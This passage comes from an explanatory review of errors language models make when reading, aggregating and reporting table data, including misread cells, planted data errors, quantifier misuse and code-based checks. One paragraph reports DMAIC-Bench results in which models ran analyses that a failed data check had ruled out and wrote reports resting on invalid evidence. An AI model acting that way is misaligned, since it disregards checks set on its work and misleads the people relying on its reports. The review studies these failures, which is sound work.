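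Checking an answer properly therefore requires knowing which cells it depends on. *TraceBack* (2026) defines these as the smallest set of cells sufficient to derive the answer. Some of them may not appear in the answer. For example, "North" fully answers the question about Q2 visits, but it depends on both the 398 and the 301.

### Repeating a slip

Reasoning models often recheck their work before answering, but in one of the study's examples this didn't catch a missed row. Qwen3-8B had to count the first-place finishes in a table of 20 cycling results. It listed the placings row by row but skipped the sixteenth, a first place, so its list had 16 first places instead of 17.

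The model then checked its count three times. It found that its list had 19 rows and tried numbering them from 0 instead of 1, but each new list left out the same row. Its final answer was 16.

Yang and colleagues conclude that, after a first error, models often rely more on their own text than on the table. This is plausible because each new word depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier list, and a short, recent list of placings is easier to copy than a column spread through a long string. In preliminary experiments, increasing the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value reduced later errors. The researchers did not test this at scale, so the explanation remains tentative.

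### Asking for care, and adding a critic

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to be careful. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to use only the table, not to omit, miscite or fabricate anything, and to make sure all cited values matched exactly. Its DRE rate on WikiTableQuestions fell from 14.04% to 12.50% and its accuracy rose by 0.37 points.

They had more success with a critic, a second model that checks the first one's responses for data referencing errors. Their strongest critic was Sonnet with the correct answers in its prompt, the same setup they had used as the judge.

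One method was to filter finished responses. The researchers sampled eight responses to each question and kept those in which the critic found the fewest errors. They could combine this with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer. They focused on questions where only some of the eight responses had errors, since filtering can do little for the others. The table gives accuracy on those questions from WikiTableQuestions.

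| Model | Average of all eight | After filtering | Majority vote | Filtering, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.59% | 70.44% | 70.84% | 73.49% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.47% | 61.83% | 62.05% | 65.80% |
| Llama4-Scout | 57.02% | 69.89% | 64.06% | 73.11% |

For the two smaller models, filtering alone did about as well as an ordinary majority vote, which needs no critic. Combining filtering with the vote scored 2.65 to 9.05 points higher than the vote alone. Across all 4,344 questions, filtering raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by only 2.1 points, from 77.55% to 79.65%.

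In the other method, the critic checks each segment as the model writes, and if it finds an error, the model writes that segment again, up to eight times. This can correct a slip before the model starts copying it. The largest gain was 11.96 points, for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench. Since the model hadn't changed, Yang and colleagues infer that most data referencing errors are avoidable slips rather than limits on what the model can do.

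These results are harder to interpret because the critic had the correct answers, which would not be available outside a test. Having the answer may also make the critic more likely to reject a segment that is heading for a wrong result, which would raise accuracy even if the critic were no better at reading tables. The researchers told Sonnet to ignore reasoning and calculation errors, and they show a case where it did so even though the final answer was wrong. Still, they treat this critic as an approximate upper limit.

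They therefore trained a small critic that works without the answers. Critic-4B started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It first learned from 2,000 of Sonnet's judgments and then practised on 5,712 more segments, with a reward for each correct verdict. The researchers measured its performance by the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of its alarms that are real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that it finds:

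F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Critic-4B averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.5% before training. The table compares the two critics when each decided which segments to rewrite. All figures cover the full test sets.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy without a critic | With Sonnet and the answers | With Critic-4B | DRE rate before and after Critic-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, WikiTableQuestions | 77.14% | 78.94% | 78.25% | 14.04% → 10.08% |
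| Qwen3-8B, FinQA | 63.21% | 63.64% | 63.47% | 33.57% → 31.21% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, WikiTableQuestions | 49.47% | 55.99% | 54.01% | 46.04% → 30.59% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B, TableBench | 54.77% | 66.73% | 61.66% | 46.86% → 32.45% |
| Llama4-Scout, WikiTableQuestions | 55.71% | 61.92% | 58.45% | 46.48% → 36.90% |

The Critic-4B column better reflects what a user could expect. The gains are mostly modest, and many errors remain. The critic barely helped on Qwen3-8B's FinQA responses, where errors were common.

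The F1 score also comes from a test in which half the segments contained errors. Errors are rarer in ordinary use, so a larger share of the alarms would be false. If precision and recall were both 78% in that balanced test, and only one segment in ten had an error, about 28% of the alarms would be correct. That is tolerable if a false alarm only means rewriting a segment, but less so if a person has to investigate each one.

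The researchers also trained a version on artificial errors, which they made by swapping values between rows or columns and deleting rows. It improved on responses like those it had trained on but got worse on FinQA and on Llama4-Scout's responses. It had apparently learned to recognize artificial errors better than natural ones.

A critic that reads only the text can also miss errors when two cells contain the same value, because the model can cite the right number after reading the wrong cell. *From Table to Cell* proposes checking whether the model's attention at each step falls on the cells specified in its plan. This could expose some errors that aren't visible in the text, although a model can attend to the right cell and still use it incorrectly.

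### Error categories in MMTU

Models make other mistakes with tables besides data referencing errors. In *MMTU*, Xing, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 28,136 questions covering 25 kinds of professional work with tables, including filling in missing values, matching records and writing database queries. The best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 69.6%.

The researchers sampled ten questions from each task and sorted the errors by hand. They also had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, classify about 11,000 of its own wrong answers.

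| Category | Sorted by hand | Sorted by o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Table understanding | 38% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning and coding | 28% | 40.3% |
| Knowledge | 18% | 16.4% |
| Other | 15% | 11.7% |

The order of the two largest categories is reversed between the columns. Unlike the other sample, the hand-sorted one gave each task equal weight, and o4-mini may not judge its own mistakes reliably.

Table understanding is also a broader category than data referencing. In one of its examples, the model correctly decided to split up the entries under "Season(s)" but gave the number of the column to the left. In another, the model identified the right person when filling in a missing name, and its only error was the format, since it wrote "D. H. McFadden" in a column that otherwise used full names.

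The figures for the finer categories are inconsistent, so they don't show exactly how many errors involved wrong rows or columns. Xing and colleagues put "row/column index misalignment" at 28.3% of o4-mini's errors, which is more than the 25.6% for table understanding, the category that contains it. They note that the totals don't add up to 100% because of formatting problems and categories invented by o4-mini, but that doesn't explain why the subcategory is larger than its parent category. At most, the figures suggest that wrong rows and columns accounted for roughly a quarter of o4-mini's errors.

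One MMTU task tests lookup alone. The researchers placed a simple fact in a cell of a real table with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, and asked the model to retrieve it. GPT-5 scored 92.0%, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 70.3%, and GPT-5-Chat, a version of GPT-5 for ordinary conversation, 54.6%. GPT-4o did worse on wide tables than on long ones, scoring 43% with 5 rows and 50 columns and 81% with 50 rows and 5 columns. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in small models reading row by row.

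### Results for newer and larger models

Yang and colleagues counted errors in the steps leading to an answer, but none of the studies of 2026's stronger models does this. Those studies report final accuracy or sort wrong answers by cause.

*Beyond Linearization* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, on all of WikiTableQuestions. It scored 78.6%, slightly more than gpt-oss-20b in the study by Yang and colleagues. The two scores don't reliably show which model reads tables better, because the studies used different prompts and the exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer written in a different form. But some of the failures were clear mistakes. Asked which of two cars had better fuel economy, the model chose the Fiat, at 46 miles per gallon, over the Mini, at 52. Asked to count the songs marked "single only", it answered 22 instead of 18 because it included songs that had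 appeared on an album.

The same work measured "structural errors", such as choosing the wrong row or column or adding up the wrong cells, in Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that is much larger than most of those Yang and colleagues tested. With GPT-5.3 as the judge, the error rate was between 19.8% and 23.1% for four text formats. It fell to 14.4% when the researchers rewrote the table as a list of separate facts, each naming its row, column and value. In one example, when asked for the first departure date in a LaTeX table, the model gave a date from the "notes" column.

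Large tables remain difficult for stronger models too. *PARTAB* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2026) tested tables with more than 45 rows or more than 10 columns. Its method groups related columns, cuts the rows into blocks of five, and has a language model choose which pieces to show the answering model. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this raised accuracy from 55.32% to 89.36% on TabFact, a set of true-or-false statements about tables, but only from 58.01% to 59.54% on WikiTableQuestions. The test sets seem to have been small, since the scores would fit about 47 statements and 131 questions. If so, the smaller gain amounts to two questions. The prompts also asked for short answers without worked reasoning, which probably put strong models at a disadvantage.

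Choosing which pieces of the table to use was the weakest step in Nahid and Rafiei's system. They examined 100 of its wrong answers and attributed 46% to relevant rows or other pieces being left out, and 28% to faulty reasoning from sufficient evidence.

Tests with pictures of tables show a similar pattern. *TableVista* (2026) sorted 100 errors by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B and classified 54% as failures of table understanding, 29% as reasoning or calculation errors, and 12% as errors in reading the image. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find the group with the lower of two values and report another figure for that group. It misread a digit, picked men instead of women, and returned 16.3 instead of 22.9. Because 16.3 was also in the table, checking only that the number appeared there would not have caught the error. In *WildTableBench* (2026), errors in locating cells increased especially sharply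 among weaker models.

Some apparent lookup errors occur because the model counts table positions differently from the test. Ahsan and colleagues asked models to identify the first cell of a table shown as an image. GPT-5.2 scored 83.8 points higher, and Gemini 3 Flash 94.8, when the prompt stated that the header was not a row and that numbering started at 0.

The rates of 35% to 46% for the weakest models in the study by Yang and colleagues therefore shouldn't be applied to the leading models of late 2026. The rate was only 5.71% for gpt-oss-20b, a small model from 2025. The kinds of error seem more likely to carry over, because stronger models still sometimes pick the wrong row, miss an item or count too many, especially in large tables. Even a low rate adds up in a long report. If each of 20 answers independently had a 5.71% chance of containing a data referencing error, the chance of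 at least one would be about 69%.

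## Reporting from tables that contain errors

So far the table has been right and the model has made the mistakes. Real tables contain mistakes too, and a model that reads every cell correctly and adds without a slip will pass them on. Suppose a clerk types North's 412 visits in Q1 as 4,120:

| Clinic | Quarter | Visits | Cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Q1 | 4,120 | 96 |
| North | Q2 | 398 | 103 |
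| South | Q1 | 275 | 61 |
| South | Q2 | 301 | 58 |

"The clinics had 5,094 visits in total" is now faithful to the table, but the figure is 3,708 visits too high. The error also raises North's share of all visits from 58% to 89% and makes its visits seem to fall by 90% in Q2, when they fell by 3%.

The table contains some evidence that the figure of 4,120 visits is wrong. At a total cost of $96 thousand, each visit would cost $23, compared with between $193 and $259 in the other three rows. An analyst who compared the columns would probably suspect an extra zero.

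Other errors leave no visible sign, such as a price that is four months out of date. In *SARC-DQ*, Besanson (2026) had four Claude models decide how much stock to order, sometimes using wrong prices that could be identified only by their date or origin. The models never flagged a problem, and in about 60% of those cases they placed a materially wrong order. The most expensive model did no better than the cheapest, which is unsurprising, since none of them could see the dates. But showing the date is not always enough. In one test in *AgentCheck* (2026), three of five agents gave India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although the record included the year.

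### Five kinds of planted error

*RADAR* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for how well models handle errors visible in a table. It covers five kinds of error, illustrated here with taxi rides.

| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | A ride with no distance |
| Bad value | A fare of −1.00, or a drop-off time of 99:99 |
| Outlier | A fare of $10,000 for a short ride |
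| Inconsistent formatting | "$18.50" in a column of plain numbers |
| Inconsistent logic | A ride that ends before it starts |

The 4,120 could count as an outlier or, because it clashes with the cost, as inconsistent logic.

For the RADAR benchmark, data scientists chose public tables, cleaned them and wrote a question about each. They then wrote programs that planted errors in at most 10% of the rows, always in places where calculating without correcting for them would give the wrong answer. The benchmark has 53 questions and, with tables of different sizes, 2,980 instances. The correct answer comes from a "recovered" table, in which the researchers have corrected the bad values or removed the rows containing them, so an answer that is faithful to the damaged table is counted as wrong.

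The table below shows the percentage of correct answers for three 2025 models that could run Python code.

| Model | Clean table | Missing | Bad value | Outlier | Formatting | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.1 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 64.6 | 73.6 | 44.6 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 50.9 | 54.7 | 83.3 | 79.2 | 41.1 |

Newer models probably score higher, but every prompt listed the five kinds of error and told the model to deal with them, which an ordinary user would rarely do.

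Running code fixed the models' arithmetic but not their judgement about how to handle errors in the table. Gu and colleagues saw models apply standard routines, such as deleting every row with a missing value, without working out what was wrong. That would fit their finding that o4-mini, using code, was right 67.6% of the time when the proper treatment was to drop rows, but only 44.8% of the time when it had to work out a replacement value from other cells.

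### Finding the rows that matter

A wrong answer on RADAR doesn't show whether the model missed the error in the table or noticed it and handled it badly. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*. They used RADAR-T, a subset of 313 instances whose tables each have ten columns and about 8,000 tokens, and had annotators review 154 of the damaged tables by hand.

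Not every error matters to every question. If someone asks only about South, the 4,120 is harmless. The researchers call a cell critical if it is both wrong and able to affect the answer:

C = E ∩ D(Q)

E is the set of cells with errors, and D(Q) is the set of cells that can affect the answer to question Q. A critical row is any row with at least one critical cell. The complete discovery rate is the percentage of tests in which the model lists all of them:

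CDR = (100 / |V|) × Σ **1**[R ⊆ R̂]

V is the collection of table versions tested, R is the set of critical rows in a version, and R̂ is the set of rows the model listed. The term **1**[R ⊆ R̂] equals 1 if the list includes every critical row and 0 otherwise. This strictness makes sense for a total, because missing a single row can make it wrong. However, the rate doesn't penalize listing rows that aren't critical, so a model could score 100% by listing the whole table.

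The first experiment tested whether the order of the rows affects discovery, as position affects the lookup of single cells. The researchers took 60 of the reviewed tables and moved the critical rows, as one block, to five positions from front to back. In 59 of them they also compared critical rows that were close together with critical rows that were spread out, keeping their average position the same. The contents, the question and the correct answer never changed. These are the complete discovery rates when models read the table without code:

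| Model | Front | Back | Close together | Spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1% | 72.8% | 72.3% | 56.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8% | 59.4% | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9% | 60.6% | 54.2% | 46.3% |

All six differences are larger than chance would readily explain, but the improvement towards the back was not always steady. MiniMax did best in the second of the five positions, so for that model the problem seems to be the first position.

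Spreading the rows out mostly caused partial failures. Qwen Plus still found 77.0% of the critical rows on average, down from 81.8%, but it more often missed at least one. The effect was larger in a separate check on 41 Wikipedia tables with deleted values. Spreading out the gaps lowered the rate at which Qwen-Turbo found every gap from 80.5% to 48.0%, and Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.2% to 35.0%. Position had a less regular effect in these tables.

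When the models could inspect the table with code, the differences were in the same direction but shrank to between 2.1 and 7.2 points, and all of them could be due to chance. A program that tests a whole column for blanks or negative numbers gives the same result in any row order. It is unknown why row order matters so much without code, because the researchers could not look inside the models.

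### Marked tables and repaired tables

The second experiment removed the need for models to find the errors themselves. Models answered the questions for all 154 reviewed tables in three versions: the original, one with every critical cell marked as a verified error, and one that the reviewers had repaired.

| Model | Code? | Original | Errors marked | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | No | 16.2% | 18.8% | 29.2% |
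| Qwen Plus | Yes | 46.8% | 56.5% | 98.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | No | 35.7% | 31.8% | 67.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Yes | 25.3% | 33.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 18.8% | 22.7% | 37.0% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 47.4% | 58.4% | 97.4% |

With code, models were 39.0 to 59.1 points more accurate on repaired tables than on tables with the errors marked. Marking the errors raised accuracy by only 8.4 to 11.0 points over the original tables, and those gains are statistically uncertain. Without code, the models did poorly on repaired tables too, presumably because they still had to do long calculations themselves.

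The gap may somewhat overstate the models' weakness. The reviewers checked their repairs against the benchmark's answer, so the repaired tables always led to that answer. But a model that chose a different, defensible repair got no credit. RADAR's designers tried to limit this problem by choosing cases with one correct treatment. The markers may also have interfered with code that expected plain numbers, though neither problem seems likely to account for a gap of 39 points or more.

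### Correct it, drop it or leave it alone

A marker on the 4,120 would show that the number is wrong, but not what to do about it. The choice changes the report:

| Treatment | Total visits | Average per row |
|---|---|---|
| Keep 4,120 | 5,094 | 1,273.5 |
| Drop the row | 974 | 324.7 |
| Correct it to 412 | 1,386 | 346.5 |

Dropping the row does little harm to the average. It ruins the total, because 974 leaves out a quarter of North's activity.

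The reviewers in the study by Zhang and colleagues corrected a row if they could reliably recover every value it needed, and otherwise dropped it. A missing body mass index can be calculated exactly from height and weight, but the clinic's correct visit count can only be estimated. At the other rows' cost per visit, $96,000 would pay for between 371 and 498 visits, so 412 is plausible but not certain. North might even have run a cheap vaccination drive, in which case 4,120 would be right and should be left alone.

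A model may also fill the gap from memory. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) examines how much language models rely on what they already know when they clean data, which matters because much of the test data is public. A remembered value may be true, but the repair is unfaithful if nothing in the table supports it.

Sometimes a model should abandon the planned calculation, but recent models often fail to. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, industrial data to analyse in stages. At each stage a check showed whether the data were fit for the next step. The models chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. In 174 cases a model recorded the correct result of a failed check and then ran the analysis that the result ruled out.

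Running a forbidden analysis is less serious if the report leaves it out, so experts also reviewed a sample of the reports. They estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the points where the model should have stopped or changed course (interval 31% to 61%). Telling GPT-6 Astra that a justified stop counted as finishing the job raised its correct decisions at such points from 23% to 79%, but also made it stop more often when it should have continued. Most of the other models improved far less.

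### Inspecting several shuffled copies

If a model's chance of spotting an error depends on the order of the rows, showing it the rows in several orders should help. Zhang and colleagues built a workflow on this idea, in which a model inspects five randomly shuffled copies of the table, each in a fresh conversation, and a program merges the suspect rows into one list. The model then checks each suspect row against the original table, follows detailed instructions on whether to correct it, drop it or leave it alone, and answers the question using code.

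| Model | Code only | Full workflow | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 54.0% | 64.9% | 10.9 (5.3 to 16.5) |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 41.2% | 49.5% | 8.3 (2.9 to 14.0) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 32.6% | 51.1% | 18.5 (11.9 to 25.6) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56.9% | 60.7% | 3.8 (−2.5 to 9.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 59.7% | 67.7% | 8.0 (2.9 to 12.5) |

The 18.5-point gain for MiniMax overstates the method's benefit. The model did better without code, at 44.4%, and the workflow beat that score by only 6.7 points.

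Shuffling the table clearly helped Qwen Plus find errors. It found every critical row in 78.7% of cases when it inspected five shuffled copies, compared with 58.9% when it inspected the table five times in the original order. Shuffling improved the accuracy of final answers by only 4.2 points, which could be due to chance. Replacing the general instructions with the detailed ones, while keeping the same list of suspect rows, added 6.4 points. Even when the list included every critical row, Qwen Plus got 39 of 111 answers wrong.

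This requires five extra inspections and another round for the repairs, and it produces more false alarms. As the number of shuffled copies rose from one to five, the average list of suspected rows grew from 6.9 to 10.0. Among 13 tables with no critical rows, the share in which Qwen Plus flagged at least one row as critical rose from 64.6% to 76.9%. A model that acted on the list without checking it would damage good data.

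### Disclosing changes and exclusions

RADAR scores only the final answer, so it doesn't measure whether models tell the reader what they changed. On a question about the clinics' total, it would give full marks to "1,386" alone and fail an answer that gave both 1,386 and 5,094 and explained the difference, even though the second answer is better for someone relying on the report.

Statisticians have long had rules for reporting data that contain errors. Examples of good practice in the US Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard C2* include flagging every value that staff filled in, naming the method, and keeping the original value beside the edited one. The standard also suggests documenting how often such changes occur. Under the American Statistical Association's *Ethical Guidelines for Statistical Practice* (2022), statisticians should also explain how defects in the data could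 affect the conclusions. APA's *JARS–Quant* reporting standards call for psychologists to state their criteria for excluding participants and defining outliers.

For the clinic table, a short note could read: "The source lists 4,120 visits for North in Q1. We used 412 because 4,120 would imply a cost of $23 per visit, compared with $193 to $259 in the other rows. With the original entry, the total would be 5,094." This note lets readers see what the table contains, understand why the total of 1,386 contradicts it, and reject the correction if they disagree.

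Writers who exclude rows from a table should say how many they excluded and why. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting clinical trials, warns that participants left out of an analysis are unlikely to be representative of the rest. Excluded rows can also be unrepresentative, for example if clinics fail to file their figures in their busiest quarters. A writer who drops North's Q1 row should therefore report "974 visits in three of the four clinic-quarters, excluding North in Q1, where the recorded figure appears to be wrong", and not call 974 the total for the half-year.

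## Totals, averages, comparisons and words such as "most"

A reader can check "North had 412 visits in Q1" against a single cell, but "Most of the visits in Q1 were at North" depends on two cells, a division and the meaning of "most". A model can get any of these wrong, even with a clean table.

### Four steps to a claim about several rows

To write such a sentence, a model has to choose the rows, read their values, compute a figure and choose words for it. In this example, it takes the two Q1 rows, reads 412 and 275, divides 412 by their sum of 687 to get 60%, and writes "most". The table shows one error at each step.

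| Step | Slip | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the rows | Divides by the visits in all four rows, 1,386 | "North had 30% of the visits in Q1." |
| Read the values | Reads the costs, 96 and 61 | "North had 61% of the visits in Q1." |
| Compute | Adds 412 and 275 to get 587 | "North had 70% of the visits in Q1." |
| Choose the words | Describes 60% too strongly | "Nearly all the visits in Q1 were at North." |

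The second slip is the hardest to notice because 61% is close to the correct figure. A model that made this slip and then wrote "most" would still produce a true sentence.

A comparison requires doing the first three steps twice, once for each side, and following the same rule both times. The clinics had 687 visits in Q1 and 699 in Q2, so "visits rose" is true of the total. "Visits rose at most clinics" is false, because they rose at only one of the two clinics, South, and fell at North.

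### Averages and their denominators

The word "average" does not specify what to divide by. The clinics' total of 1,386 visits averages 346.5 per row of the table, 693 per clinic and 231 per month.

Averages of ratios are trickier. There are two ways to work out the average cost per visit, where *c* is the cost in a row, *v* is the number of visits and *n* is the number of rows:

Σ*c* / Σ*v* = $318,000 / 1,386 = $229

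(1/*n*) × Σ(*c*/*v*) = ($233 + $259 + $222 + $193) / 4 = $227

The first method gives every visit equal weight, whereas the second gives every row equal weight, so that South's 275 visits in Q1 count as much as North's 412. Most readers would take "the average cost of a visit" to mean $229.

The two results are close only because the rows are similar. Suppose a third clinic opened in the last week of June and had 10 visits at a total cost of $10 thousand. The first method would give $235 and the second $381. A writer can prevent the confusion by stating the method, as in "$229 per visit (total cost divided by total visits)".

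### What "most" means in a table

Words such as "all", "some" and "most" are called quantifiers. In formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, a quantifier expresses a relation between two sets. For a table, both are sets of rows. The restrictor, R, contains the rows the sentence is about, and the scope, S, contains the rows with the property in question.

The example property is having more than 390 visits. Two of the four rows have it, both North's (412 and 398). The last two columns show which statements are true when R is the whole table and when R is only North's two rows.

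| Quantifier | Condition | Whole table | North only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | R ⊆ S (every row in R is also in S) | False | True |
| Some | R ∩ S ≠ ∅ (at least one row is in both) | True | True |
| No | R ∩ S = ∅ (no row is in both) | False | False |
| Most | size(R ∩ S) > size(R) / 2 | False | True |
| At least half | size(R ∩ S) ≥ size(R) / 2 | True | True |
| Exactly *n*, here 2 | size(R ∩ S) = *n* | True | True |

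Two rows out of four is exactly half, so "at least half" is true and "most" is false. A small change to the sentence can make "most" true. With a threshold of 300 visits instead of 390, three rows qualify.

A sentence can meet these conditions and still mislead. "Most of North's quarters had more than 390 visits" is true by the definition, but it suggests an exception that doesn't exist. "All quarters with more than 500 visits were at South" is true because the table has no such quarters and therefore no counterexample, but many readers would conclude that South had at least one.

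### Testing statements by running code

These conditions are precise enough for a program to check, and Eida and colleagues relied on this in their STAT-TO-TEXT study. They used 15-row tables invented by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on subjects such as health, sport and farming. Each model wrote 20 statements about a table. It then received the column names and its statements, but not the cells, and wrote a Python function to test each statement. The researchers ran these functions on the full table.

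They withheld the cells so that the model would write a general test rather than one tailored to particular values. But the model then has to guess how the table spells its categories, so the prompt for the Llama models included instructions for handling different spellings of "yes" and "no".

People also judged the statements from 30 tables per model. The last two columns below come from that sample.

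| Model | Tables completed | Statements within the table's contents | True, according to the program | True, according to people | Program and people agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 100% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 75.3% | 91.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78 | 96.0% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95 | 99.5% | 93.8% | 96.5% | 97.5% |

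(The paper's text puts both OpenAI models at 90% or more, but its results table gives 87.3% for the smaller one.)

A presence check, which tests only whether a reported number appears somewhere in the source, would miss many of Llama 3.1 8B's false statements, because those statements used only what was in the table. It would also reject a correct total such as 1,386.

One false statement from gpt-oss-120b, about a table of 15 patients, was "Most patients older than 60 have cholesterol above 200 mg/dL". Three of the six patients over 60 had cholesterol above 200, so the statement was false by the same margin as "most" in the clinic table.

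Some of the true statements were not very informative. Eight of the model's 20 statements about these patients were generalizations about only one or two people, although the prompt had warned against this. For example, "No hypertension patient is a smoker" was true, but only one patient had hypertension.

#### How far to trust the programs

The programs and the people agreed on 91.2% of the 2,400 statements in the sample. In 172 of the 211 disagreements, the program rejected a statement that people considered true, so the programs' accuracy figures are probably too low.

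The published percentages are detailed enough to split the disagreements by model. Each model had 600 statements in the sample.

| Model that wrote the program | True statements rejected | False statements accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 14 | 1 |

The programs from gpt-oss-120b accepted almost no false statements, but 14 of the 34 statements they rejected were true. They are therefore a good filter for a report that can lose a few correct sentences, but they overstate how often the model is wrong.

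Llama 3.1 8B made basic mistakes in its programs. One treated "most" as "all" and rejected a claim that most employees had a rating of at least 4.0, because one employee was rated 3.8. Another found a corn farm that used 611 kg of fertilizer and counted it as evidence against the claim that at least one corn farm used less than 645 kg. In at least eight of the disagreements, a program reported no violations and still returned "false".

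Each model tested its own statements, so a model that took "most" to include exactly half could write a false sentence and then a test that passed it. The counts of accepted errors suggest this was rare for the larger models. The scores also leave out tables where a model didn't finish its statements or its program didn't run. If those were the harder tables, the scores are too high. This matters most for gpt-oss-20b, which lost 22 of the 100 tables.

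The models also chose which claims to make, so the same model may have scored well partly by making easier ones. It used "all" statements especially often and covered on average 75% of the five quantifier categories per table, compared with 99% for Llama 3.1 70B.

### Counting and adding over long lists

Fifteen rows is a short table, and models handle lists of about that length well. In *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters almost perfectly counted the items in lists of up to 20.

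Li (2026), in *User as Code*, tested Gemini 3 Flash on longer lists of JSON records, such as trips, meals and purchases. The model answered 100 questions that required counts, sums, averages and comparisons over 20 to 500 records. Without tools, it got 94% right. It made no mistakes with 20 or 100 records and scored 90% with 50, 200 and 500. Li concludes that accuracy declines beyond 100 records, but there were only 20 questions per length, so 90% means just two mistakes. With Python, the model answered every question correctly and cost less, at 1.4 cents per question instead of 2.4, because it wrote much shorter reasoning.

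Results are far worse when a system sees only some of the records. One memory system in Li's comparison retrieved the 20 entries that best matched each question. It answered every question correctly with 20 records, but only 15% with 200. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a table of 48,213 car listings, 1,284 of them for Toyotas made after 2015. A short prompt can hold only a sample of those 1,284, and the average price of that sample may differ from the average for all of them.

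Very long inputs are hard even when the model receives everything. For Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *Oolong*, models read long lists of short texts, each with a date and a user number, and answered questions such as which category of text was most common. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens. This was despite partial credit for near misses, since a count earned

score = 0.75^|*y* − *ŷ*|

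where *y* is the true count and *ŷ* the model's. Being off by one earned 0.75, and being off by ten earned about 0.06.

To find out whether the models were miscounting or misclassifying, the researchers labelled every text with its correct category, which made the list much like a table. Scores rose by only 0.79 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lay in finding and counting the relevant entries. At 256,000 tokens, some failures were obvious because the models gave no answer. Gemini 3 Pro reached its output limit on 45% of the questions before giving an answer, and GPT-5.2 attempted only 32%.

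The hardest case is a list of identical items. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models strings of a repeated symbol and measured how long a string each could usually count exactly. The median was 50 items and the maximum 627. Turning on reasoning gave no median gain across 77 models, although it used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Rows in a table are easier to count because they differ, so a model can list them by name and keep its place. Li's results with 500 records fit this.

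The wrong counts in Dai and Fan's test were often plausible. Some were round numbers, and others were off by a round amount. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 errors. A reader given 340 instead of 440 could not tell from the answer alone that it was wrong.

### What code corrects

Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested models on JSON data about hotels, flights, shoes and company filings. Their test included 324 aggregation questions. The model either answered directly, without showing any working, or wrote a Python function, which the researchers ran. They also tried adding a schema, a description of the data's fields and types. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers for some of the models.

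| Model | Direct answer | Code | Code, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 74.1% | 84.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.6% | 72.2% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.4% | 79.3% | 84.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.3% | 88.6% | 96.6% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 35.5% | 31.8% | 39.8% |

Without the schema, code was better than direct answers for 13 of the 15 models, partly because the models weren't allowed to show any working when they answered directly. When the researchers let them reason step by step and scored them more leniently, direct answers were better than code on aggregation for 10 of the 15. For simple lookups, direct answers were better for 10 of the 15 even without reasoning. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

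Bolourani and colleagues isolated the computing step more cleanly. They gave the models every row needed to answer 45 questions, 41 about counts and four about sums. Then they added statistics that a program had computed from the data.

| Model | Rows only | Rows and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.7% | 93.3% |

Both conditions used the same rows, so the gains did not come from finding more data. Even though the statistics could include the answer itself, Qwen2.5-7B still got a fifth of the questions wrong. Qwen3.5-9B, the newest of the three, answered only three more questions correctly, which could be chance.

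Code can be reliable on well-defined tasks. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models* (2026), programs written by a Qwen model answered all 1,200 aggregation tasks correctly, using an average of 1,260 output tokens per task.

Microsoft gave similar advice to users of Excel's COPILOT function, which sent a prompt and a range of cells to a language model from inside a formula. Its help page told them to avoid the function for numerical calculations and recommended ordinary formulas such as SUM and AVERAGE instead, and XLOOKUP for lookups. The function never left testing. Microsoft's *MC1454373* (2026), a notice to administrators, announced that it would end on 14 September 2026 and directed users to the Copilot side pane.

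### What code leaves

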